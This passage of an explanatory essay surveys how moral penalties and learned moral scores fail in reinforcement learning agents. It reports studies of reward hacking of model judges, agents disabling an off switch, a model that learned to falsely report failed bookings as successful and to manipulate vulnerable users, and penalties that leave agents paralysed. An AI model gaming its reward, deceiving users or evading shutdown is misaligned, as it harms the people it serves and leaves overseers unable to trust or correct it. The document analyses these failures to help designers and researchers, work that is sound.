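But the stepwise baseline fails when an agent should undo the effects of its own actions. In a 2020 example from Krakovna and colleagues, the agent has to open a door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase. The agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. At the next step, the vase would already break by default, so closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. In a baseline that runs from the start of the episode, the vase stays intact, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

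| Baseline | Lets the diner eat | Leaves the rescued vase alone | Closes the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inaction from the start | Yes | No, in most versions | Yes |
| Stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes | No |

In the last two columns, the agent reverses an effect of its own. Closing the door undoes a harm, while returning the vase to the belt undoes a benefit, so the two cases have seemingly opposite requirements. A penalty for any distance from the baseline can't distinguish them, but a well-being penalty that counts only losses can, because the vase's owner is no worse off for having it back intact.

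Penalizing only losses has its own drawback, because it may not deter an agent from disabling its off switch. In another of the 2018 tests, the agent could disable a switch that would otherwise end the episode early. With the inaction baseline, agents whose penalty covered only lost possibilities disabled the switch, while those whose penalty covered every change left it alone. A well-being penalty would also fail to deter the agent if disabling the switch hurt nobody directly.

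The 2020 work also offers a simple check for interference. The designer sets the task reward to zero and keeps only the moral term. If any policy then scores higher than doing nothing, the term gives the agent a reason to interfere. The paper's own method, which rewards an agent for keeping future tasks possible, fails this check without a baseline, and the agent took the sushi in every episode. When the reward covered only tasks that would also have been possible if the agent had done nothing, the agent never took it.

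The proof that this remedy works covers only environments without randomness, and the method needs a lot of computation. The exact version ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. An agent using a neural-network approximation left about one box stuck per episode, compared with three for an agent with no extra term, but still occasionally took the sushi.

Any inaction baseline also depends on predicting a world in which the agent did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect model for this in 2018, which designers won't have outside a grid world. Training with an imperfect model is risky too. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that, on large sets of policies, an inaccurate simulator will almost always rank some pair of policies in the wrong order, even if the reward is correct.

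### Refusing to finish

A charge that falls due at the end of a task gives the agent a reason not to reach the end. Suppose the delivery robot loses 1 per step, γ is 0.9, and it will lose C on delivery because of how others will fare afterwards. If it wanders forever, its return is

−(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = −10

If it delivers after n steps, its return is

−10 + 0.9ⁿ · (10 − C)

The robot does best by delivering as soon as it can if C is below 10, and by never arriving if C is above 10, because every delivery is then worse than none.

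C can be large even if the robot has done no harm. In the expected-return version of the reward, the final term is the next agent's total expected return, which includes the negative rewards it ordinarily gets from its own work. If that agent has a hard job ahead, its expected return might be −20 even in a spotless kitchen.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that every optimal policy finishes with probability 1 if there is no discounting, the agent's own reward is negative at every step, and some policy is certain to finish from any state. Under these conditions, a policy with any chance of never finishing has an expected return of minus infinity, which is worse than the finite expected return of a policy that is certain to finish, however large the final penalty.

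Each condition on the reward matters. With discounting, the total penalty for wandering can't exceed 10 in this example. If steps carry no penalty, the robot can wait without losing points, and if it earns points along the way, waiting raises its total reward.

In a test, this failure looks like a series of harmless episodes that all reach the time limit. The designer can also apply the final penalty when time runs out, so that stalling no longer avoids it. Measuring the penalty from a baseline helps too, because a harmless delivery then incurs none, but a robot that has already trampled the flowers still has a reason not to finish. Applying a penalty at every step removes the incentive to delay, but the designer must then know others' rewards throughout the task.

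A positive moral reward can also keep an agent from finishing its task. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a master's thesis from 2025, an agent one step from its delivery point walked around it. Delivery would have ended the episode and the chance to earn a reward for pulling someone out of the water. The person in this version was in no danger of drowning, so a real robot could have delivered the parcel and then helped. The thesis attributes the behaviour to how the training episodes ended, which a designer can change.

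### Paying for harm with good deeds

When gains and losses go into the same sum, an agent can do harm without penalty if it also produces enough gains. Capping gains, as in the losses-only reward of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

In the storm example, covering the greenhouse keeps the neighbour's well-being at 9, against an inaction baseline of 7. If the penalty applies only to losses, the robot gets no reward for this. But it can then take the shortcut across the flowers, which lowers her well-being by 2, without a penalty, because she is still at the baseline of 7. If she wanted both the greenhouse and the flowers, the robot has cancelled out her benefit to save itself a few steps.

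A designer can detect this by recording harms and benefits separately, because they cancel to zero in the net figure. The designer can fix it by penalizing each harmful action when it happens and giving no credit for earlier good deeds. However, the agent then has no reason to repair damage it has already done, as the comparison of penalty formulas showed.

Rewards for good deeds create a stronger incentive, because an agent may be able to cause the problem it is rewarded for solving. The thesis on reason-based agents predicts that an agent rewarded for each person it rescues from the water would push people in so that it could pull them out again. The author did not observe this in an experiment, because she designed the reward to avoid it. Her agent received a reward only when the water went from having someone in it to having nobody in it.

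This agent is rewarded only when no one is left in the water, so pushing in five people and rescuing them all would earn it no more than pushing in and rescuing one. The design still relies on the training episode ending once everyone is safe, because otherwise the agent could push someone in, rescue them and collect the reward again. The order of rescue also doesn't affect the reward. In one scenario, the agent knocked a second person into the river on its way to a rescue, then saved that person before the one who was already in the water.

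Another agent in the thesis learned from a weighted sum of task and moral rewards. It predicted where a passer-by would fall into the water, walked there and waited. Someone fell in during 874 of 1,000 test episodes, and the agent earned the rescue reward in all 874 without pushing anybody. But the reward gave it no reason to prevent a fall, and counting only rescues can't reveal this. A well-being penalty would at least penalize the fall itself, provided the well-being estimate covered the fright and the cold water as well as drowning.

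### Too much caution, or none

An agent can also avoid every charge by doing nothing. Suppose a delivery earns 20, the long route costs 8, and waiting at the depot costs nothing. At each of the 8 steps there is a 1% chance of startling a passer-by, which is a harm of 20. The expected harm is 8 × 0.01 × 20 = 1.6, so the trip is worth

12 − 1.6λ

When λ is above 7.5, the robot stays at the depot and causes no recorded harm, so the designer has to check deliveries as well as harm.

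The thesis contains a clear case, although it involves a *shield* (a filter that blocks risky actions) rather than a penalty. The agent could use either of two bridges, and a person stood permanently on the nearer one. An agent trained without the shield learned to take the nearer bridge. When the shield was then turned on, the agent kept trying to step onto that bridge and the shield kept blocking it. In 1,000 episodes it pushed nobody but made no deliveries. An agent trained with the shield on took the other bridge, pushed nobody and delivered every time. Both agents would score the same on a count of people pushed.

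Heavy penalties can also make an agent less careful. Some of the penalties that Krakovna and colleagues tested in 2018 depended only on whether the agent could still restore the baseline state. In their Box world, the agent has to push a box aside to reach its goal, and any push makes the starting state unreachable. The agent therefore received the maximum penalty whether it moved the box carefully or jammed it into a corner permanently. It took the shorter path and jammed the box, whichever baseline the penalty used.

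A well-being penalty also has this flaw if it applies only once per episode, as MoralityGym's norm against pushing does. Making the penalty grow with the damage fixes this, but requires the designer to estimate how bad each harm is, not just detect it.

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues has a practical rule for avoiding paralysis, which is to use the largest penalty weight at which the agent still completes its task. But the rule assumes that the task is always worth doing. If the only way to deliver a parcel were across the garden, a designer following the rule would choose a weight low enough for the robot to cross it.

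### Proxies that miss the point

A rule often replaces what matters with something easier to measure. The Craftax rule on self-defence, for example, depends only on whether a hostile creature is within 5 tiles. Distance has some connection with danger, but an archer 8 tiles away may be shooting at the agent, and a creature 2 tiles away may be retreating.

The agent can also get round the rule by walking towards a distant creature until it is 5 tiles away and then attacking. The rule then treats the kill as self-defence, even though the agent made the encounter more dangerous by approaching. The Craftax study doesn't report this behaviour. A tester could plot the distance of each kill and check for a cluster just inside the limit. A more direct test would compare pairs of scenes with the same distance but different levels of threat.

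A better rule would depend on whether the creature was attacking and whether the agent could have escaped. Checking either condition takes more information than measuring a distance, and checking the second requires predicting what would have happened if the agent had run. Each new condition also adds a boundary that an agent can exploit.

The thesis on reason-based agents reports an actual mismatch between an agent's reward and its duties. A simulated moral judge taught the agent its duties, and its standard was that the agent should not step onto or move along the bridge while somebody else was on it. The reward penalised only pushes, so the agent walked onto the occupied bridge and stopped short of a collision. The judge kept correcting the agent's reasoning, even though that reasoning was already right.

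It isn't obvious which standard is better. The judge's rule delays the parcel unnecessarily if only falls matter, but if people on a narrow bridge are afraid of an approaching robot, the reward leaves out a real harm. We can't tell from the thesis's numbers which standard is better, because nobody had decided what the rule was supposed to protect.

The thesis suggests two alternatives to writing such rewards by hand. One is to learn the reward from human feedback, so that the person who explains the duty also shapes what counts as fulfilling it. The other is to state the duty in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "eventually", and derive the reward from that. According to the thesis, logical formulas should reduce reward hacking, but a formula may not match what the judge had in mind. The thesis proposes starting from formulas and correcting them with feedback,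 but leaves this to future work.

### Harm through what people believe

Penalties usually cover harm to bodies and property, but an agent can also harm people by changing what they know or believe. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) defines the effects in its title as changes to anyone's knowledge or beliefs that the agent's objective did not specify. For example, a robot might move your keys, so that you are wrong about where they are, or change your password, so that you no longer know it. Even a true belief can do harm, as when an assistant tells someone during a pandemic that the shopping centre is open, and they go there and catch the disease.

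An adapted version of the expected-return reward is meant to cover some of these cases. The original scores the final state by V(s′), which isn't enough when people can't see everything, because two people in the same kitchen will act differently if they believe the plates are in different places. The adapted version uses V(h, s′), where h is everything the person has observed.

The experiments took place in a simulated kitchen where a robot cooks before a human comes in. The human hasn't watched the robot work and can't see inside closed cupboards. Klassen and colleagues compared their reward with two others, one with no extra term and one with a term that wrongly assumes the human can see everything. The table shows how much the human lost because of the robot.

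| Situation | No extra term | Assumes the human sees everything | Uses what the human has seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human wants the dishes | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Human wants the utensils | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Human wants the dishes but checks only one cupboard | Cannot finish | 0 | 0 |
| Wet floor with a warning sign | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Expired food in an open cupboard | 8 | 8 | 0 |

In the first three situations, the robot with the new reward gave up 4 extra points of its own to put everything back where the human expected it. The robot that assumed the human could see everything put everything in the cupboard that would be most convenient for someone who knew where to look. For a human who wanted the utensils, this was slightly worse than having no extra term. The same robot walked over the warning sign and knocked it down because it assumed the human could see the water.

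These are small demonstrations with hand-written human behaviour, and the robot knew the possible value functions in advance. In the last row, the robot protected the human by closing the cupboard, so the human never learned about the food. That was harmless here, but a penalty based only on outcomes rewards an agent for keeping people ignorant whenever ignorance leaves them better off. It would reward hiding the news from Bob as much as warning him about the disease.

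The method also doesn't penalise deception as such. Klassen and colleagues note that it can penalise a false belief only if the belief lowers the person's expected return. If the robot tramples the flowers and tells the neighbour that a dog did it, the lie goes unpenalised as long as it doesn't affect what happens to her next. This gap matters more when a penalty reduces another kind of harm, since the text-game agents that killed less tended to deceive more.

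A designer who thinks that deceiving people is wrong in itself needs a separate penalty for false beliefs. The agent would then have to model what each person believes, which it can't observe directly. Rewarding it for leaving beliefs unchanged would be easier but wouldn't work, because a belief can become false when the world changes. For example, a neighbour who doesn't know her flowers have been knocked down still believes they are standing.

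## How learned moral scores go wrong

A trained model can fill some of the gaps in a hand-written penalty, because it learns from many people's judgements rather than relying on one designer's foresight. But it also makes its own mistakes, and an agent trained on its scores tends to drift towards situations where the scores are wrong.

### Why training finds the errors

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the score from a model acting as judge into three parts:

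score = true quality + bias + noise

It defines reward hacking as optimisation pressure building up on the bias instead of the true quality.

Noise alone would do limited damage. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) covers the case where true quality and noise are independent and both follow a bell curve. If they vary equally, half of any gain in the score is real on average, so an action that scores 2 points above average is expected to be 1 point better. A higher score still means a better action on average.

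Bias is worse because it favours particular kinds of action, which an agent can learn to repeat. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Two appear 49% of the time each and have true acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third appears 2% of the time and has a true acceptability of 0.4, but it gets the highest score because of a superficial feature. It could be an apology from the delivery robot that uses many caring phrases but doesn't offer to repair anything.

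The score weights true acceptability at 0.6 and the superficial feature at 0.4. If only the third output has that feature, the scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. Training multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(score / T), then rescales the results to sum to 1. A smaller T means stronger optimisation.

| T | Share of the third output | Average score | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
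| Before training | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Mild optimisation helps because it mostly replaces the mediocre output with the good one. Stronger optimisation favours the third output, which the score overrates, so true acceptability falls below its starting level while the score keeps rising. A test on the untrained model's outputs would give little warning, because the error affects only one in fifty of them.

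*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if a score is too high by the same amount for every output, it still ranks them correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring one does no harm. That argument covers a single choice, but when an agent loses reward at every step, a constant error adds up over a longer route, as false alarms did in the garden.

### From reward models to model judges

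Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall on a larger scale, using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons of pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against the smaller models. The language model's gold score rose at first and later fell.

In one of their two methods, *best-of-n*, the language model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest learned score. The gain in gold score followed

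gain = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with log d replacing the second d in the formula.

More data and larger reward models gave better results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat guessing. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation even in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

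Developers now often use a general language model as the judge and give it a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good answer. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong judge. Three frontier models then checked the results. The table shows how many of the criteria newly accepted by the training judge were rejected by all three.

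| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

The most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. The same mistake could easily happen with a moral rubric. If a criterion requires the robot to admit the damage and offer to repair it, a judge that accepts the admission alone teaches the robot to admit damage without offering to repair it.

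Even when the model was trained with the strong judge, evaluators who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while those without it preferred the untrained one. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The rubric left out some of what makes an answer good, just as a partial list of harms leaves out some harms.

A judge's accuracy is also a poor guide to which of its mistakes an agent will exploit. A bad answer earns an undeserved reward only if the agent gives it and the judge accepts it. Suppose the judge accepts one kind of bad answer 90% of the time, but the agent gives it only once in 1,000 attempts. The judge accepts another kind 30% of the time, and the agent gives it once in 100 attempts. Over 1,000 attempts, the first kind earns 0.9 undeserved rewards on average and the second earns 3, so the agent is likely to learn the second kind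 first.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin tested this prediction in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), using several judges of mathematical answers. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the first error to take hold was the one with the highest product of the two rates. The error that the judge accepted most often took hold first in only 6 of those runs. In one comparison, a judge with 98% accuracy was exploited in all three runs, while a judge with 93% accuracy was exploited in only one of three. The trained model was small, and Lyu and colleagues had planted the bad answers in it because they were otherwise too rare to spread, so the experiment is better evidence for the mechanism than for how often exploitation will happen.

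Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, where correct answers were rare, so an undeserved reward stood out. If the same holds for moral scores, the risk of exploitation is greatest where acting well is difficult, such as when every route to the parcel's destination crosses somebody's garden.

### Harms that are missing from the data

A model can also be wrong about something because its training data never included it. This happened in the Craftax study by Singh and colleagues, who wrote one utility by hand and fitted another to data. To fit the second, they collected episodes from agents they had already trained, ranked pairs of episodes with their own rule, and trained a small neural network to reproduce the rankings.

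For the rules on killing and on cutting wood, the data included episodes with up to 11 and 26 violations, and the fitted utility fell steadily as violations increased. For the ban on distant kills, no episode had more than one violation. The network learned that one violation is much worse than none, but nothing in the data told it about a second. At a game score of 40, it gave these utilities:

| Violations in the episode | Fitted utility |
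|---|---|
| 1 | −26.2 |
| 3 | −21.9 |

An agent that has already broken the rule once can therefore gain 4.3 by breaking it twice more. Agents trained on this utility scored 35.2 on average, compared with 36.7 for the hand-written one, and were no safer. The scores varied too much between runs for that gap to mean much, and the agents rarely broke this rule. The reversed ranking is more important because it would matter in any environment where the agent had a reason to break the rule.

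The same gap is likely wherever a designer collects data from agents that mostly behave well. Serious harms are rare in such data, and combinations of them are rarer still, so the model has to extrapolate in the cases where errors do the most damage. An ordinary accuracy test won't reveal the problem if the test episodes come from the same agents.

One remedy is to add invented or simulated episodes with several serious harms to the training data. Another is to build what the designer already knows into the learned utility. The hand-written utility subtracts a set amount for each violation, so three violations can never score higher than one at the same game score. A designer could put the same restriction on the learned utility and use the data only to estimate the size of each drop.

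### Changing the person who gives the score

If an agent is rewarded according to how people say they are doing, rather than a guess, it can raise its reward by influencing their answers. For example, it could persuade the neighbour that she never cared about the flowers.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse what happens when an agent can change the preferences it is supposed to satisfy. In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his normal state. The original Bob rates being shown this material at −100, and the converted Bob rates it at +100. If doing nothing is worth 0, showing it for n steps in a row earns

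−100 + 100(n − 1)

The total is positive once n reaches 3, so a system that maximises Bob's ratings over three or more steps will convert him. Shortening the horizon would prevent this but encourage other kinds of influence. A system that optimises only one step ahead will show clickbait, because its objective doesn't include the later loss of trust.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's judgements should count. The table gives five of them.

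| What counts | Problem |
|---|---|
| Bob's rating at each moment | The system converts him if it has three or more steps |
| Bob's final judgement of everything | The system converts him even with only one step |
| Bob's initial judgement | If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one |
| The judgement he would have had without the system | It gives the system no credit for improving his views further, and can still reward unwanted influence |
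| Only policies that every possible Bob finds at least as good as inaction | In this example, the system can do nothing |

All eight either risk unwanted influence or make the system too cautious. We also can't use the mathematics to tell bad influence from good. If we replace the conspiracy theories with a hobby that Bob dreads and comes to love, the numbers stay the same, but many people would want the system to encourage him. A designer has to decide which changes are legitimate before writing the reward, and can't settle this using reports of well-being.

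In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether such behaviour appears in practice. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The conversations covered personal problems, travel bookings, advice about risky choices and politics.

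Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking failed, the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded, because users who couldn't see the error gave better ratings. In conversations about personal problems, it learned to encourage harmful habits when the user would reward it.

Even when only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from the description of their character and gave it to them, while behaving appropriately with nearly everyone else. Averaging well-being across all users would hide this harm. If each of those users lost 10 points of well-being and nobody else lost any, the average loss would be 0.2 points, and the harmed users would have rated the model more highly.

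Language models played the users, so the experiment shows what this kind of training can produce if some people respond as the simulated users did, but not how many people would. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful. Williams and colleagues cite a concurrent study with real annotators that found similar effects in lower-stakes tasks.

Mixing in standard safety examples did little to prevent the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another model classified as harmful worked only in some settings. More generally, penalising detected harm can also teach an agent to avoid detection.

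### When gaming spreads to other tasks

An agent that learns to exploit one score may also behave worse elsewhere. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviours consistently carried over to new topics within the same kind of conversation, and often to other kinds of conversation. They cite earlier work that found similar transfer when researchers deliberately wrote flawed rewards.

The trained models scored about the same as the original model on tests of toxicity and often on tests of *sycophancy*, telling people what they want to hear. When only 2% of users had been vulnerable, any difference from the original model disappeared. The misconduct may not have spread that far, or the tests may have lacked the cues that trigger it. Models that had received extra safety examples sometimes scored better on these tests than the original model, but they were still harmful in the conversations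 they had trained on.

A flaw in one part of a moral penalty's score can therefore affect behaviour that the designer thought was unrelated. A robot that learns to misreport damage to gardens may also misreport late parcels. After finding that an agent has exploited its score, a designer should test it on other tasks as well as in the situations where the exploitation began.

### Whose judgements the labels contain

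A learned score can also match its labels perfectly and still be wrong for some of the people it is meant to protect, because labels record the judgements of particular people following particular instructions. The Jiminy Cricket annotators all applied the same written scale, so their close agreement doesn't show whether other people would accept a scale on which killing an animal is as bad as theft. In Craftax, the researchers wrote a single rule to generate the rankings used to fit the utility, so the network could only reproduce their view.

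Annotators disagree even about questions with a large factual component. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their three frontier judges with human graders on medical and science criteria. The judges scored about 80 out of 100 on a measure that balances false positives and false negatives, which is in the range earlier benchmarks found when comparing human graders with one another. People might well disagree more about whether an act is wrong, because they can agree on the facts and still weigh them differently.

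More labels can average out random disagreement, such as careless mistakes, but not a consistent difference between groups. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) added random noise to 300,000 comparisons, which changed about a third of the labels. Performance still improved with more data in much the same way.

Suppose 70% of the people on a street don't mind a robot crossing their front lawn and 30% consider it an intrusion. A classifier trained on majority votes learns that crossing is fine, so the robot crosses every lawn without a penalty. A model trained to predict the share of people who object gives every lawn a score of 0.3. That score is wrong for every household, since each one either minds or doesn't. Collecting more labels would only make the 0.3 estimate more precise.

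The obvious solution is a score that depends on who is affected. This would protect the 30%, but the agent, or at least its training signal, would have to distinguish between people. Williams and colleagues note that paid annotators are harder to exploit than users because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate it. A personalised score loses some of this protection against exploitation. One compromise is to base the personalisation only on simple, stable facts, such as which households have asked the robot to keep off the lawn, and to leave out moods and opinions.

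### Caution and multiple scorers

If a score is uncertain, the designer can charge the agent for the doubt:

H = average estimate + k · spread between estimates

Suppose five models score the harm of an action at 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. Their average is 0.26 and their standard deviation is 0.32, so with k = 1 the agent is penalised for a harm of 0.58, the sum of the two. If all five models had scored the harm at 0.26, the agent would be penalised for only that amount. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier studies in which cautious scores and groups of reward models reduced over-optimisation.

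This approach would probably have helped with the fitted utility in Craftax. Nothing in the data determined the value of a second violation, so several networks fitted to the same episodes might well have disagreed about it. The approach helps much less when the scorers share a mistake. In the rubric experiments, the weak judge made about seven times as many wrongful approvals as the strong one, but the mix of mistakes was almost the same. Combining two judges like these would leave many of their shared errors undetected. A high k also discourages anything unfamiliar, including a rescue that the scorers have never seen.

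*Rubric Dropout* (2026) varies the scoring in a way that takes less computation. At each training step, the program removes a random part of the rubric, so the agent can't count on any single faulty criterion. Removing 30–50% of the criteria worked best in medical and science tasks. The method can't help with a harm that no criterion covers.

### New labels during training

Labels collected before training describe the agent's old behaviour. As the agent changes, people can label its new behaviour, including actions that exploit the score. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining reward models on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last.

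The results from Lyu and colleagues suggest focusing on errors that the current agent makes often and the judge often accepts. Correcting them one at a time may not be enough. In four runs, the researchers blocked one kind of bad answer with a rule, and the model went on to exploit another.

*Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate software through its visual interface, describes a method that trains the reward model on the agent's own behaviour. It also describes a judge that checks the state of the software instead of relying on a record of the agent's actions. For the delivery robot, the equivalent would be checking the flower bed. Keeping judges reliable under prolonged training is still an open problem, according to the survey.

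New labels are also less reliable when the agent affects the people who provide them. If the agent has turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, asking him again only confirms that he likes the material. People who have had no contact with the agent can provide labels without this problem, though they may know less about what matters to Bob.

### Limits on drift

Another common remedy is to penalise the agent for moving too far from its starting policy, usually measured by KL divergence. In the three-output example, T is the strength of this penalty, and a T of about 0.1 worked better than either no training or much stronger optimisation. However, that value is hard to find without knowing the true acceptability.

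Aouad and colleagues offer a rule for setting the limit. In their theory, the largest achievable improvement grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence. A designer should therefore let K grow with log M, since a larger K brings no further benefit and risks over-optimisation. The logarithm grows slowly, and going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit on improvement by only about 40%. The growth with M matched experiments in which a 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human preferences. Those experiments selected or reweighted existing answers, so the rule still needs testing with real people and full reinforcement learning.

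A drift limit mainly stops the agent before the damage grows. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as ending training early, although they warn that this may depend on their settings. They also note that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially. *Better Call Reward* (2026), for example, trained a model on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45, the model's reward rose while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. The estimated KL divergence stayed below 0.01 throughout, so a limit loose enough to allow any useful learning might not have prevented the fall.

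Mahmoud and colleagues propose a different signal for when to stop training. They measured how much more likely the model was to give certain answers when it could see the rubric than when it couldn't. In all four main runs, this gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the point where the frontier judges rated the model highest. But the reward from the weak judge kept rising until about the end of training.

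### Feedback after the consequences are known

People often rate an action before they know what it did. In the booking experiment, the user gives a good rating because the model falsely says the ticket is booked. If the user gave the rating after arriving at the airport, the model would lose reward for the lie. A later rating would also help in the garden case, because the neighbour could inspect her flowers before rating the delivery.

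The delay slows training and makes it harder to tell which of the robot's actions caused the result. Waiting also provides no protection if the agent has changed the person's standards in the meantime. In the conspiracy example, Bob's final judgement is the worst guide because the system has changed the standards he judges by. Later feedback therefore supplies missing information about what happened, but it needs a second check on whether the agent has influenced the person giving it. One option is to compare the neighbour's later rating with what she said she wanted before the robot arrived, and to have someone who has never dealt with the robot look into any large change.
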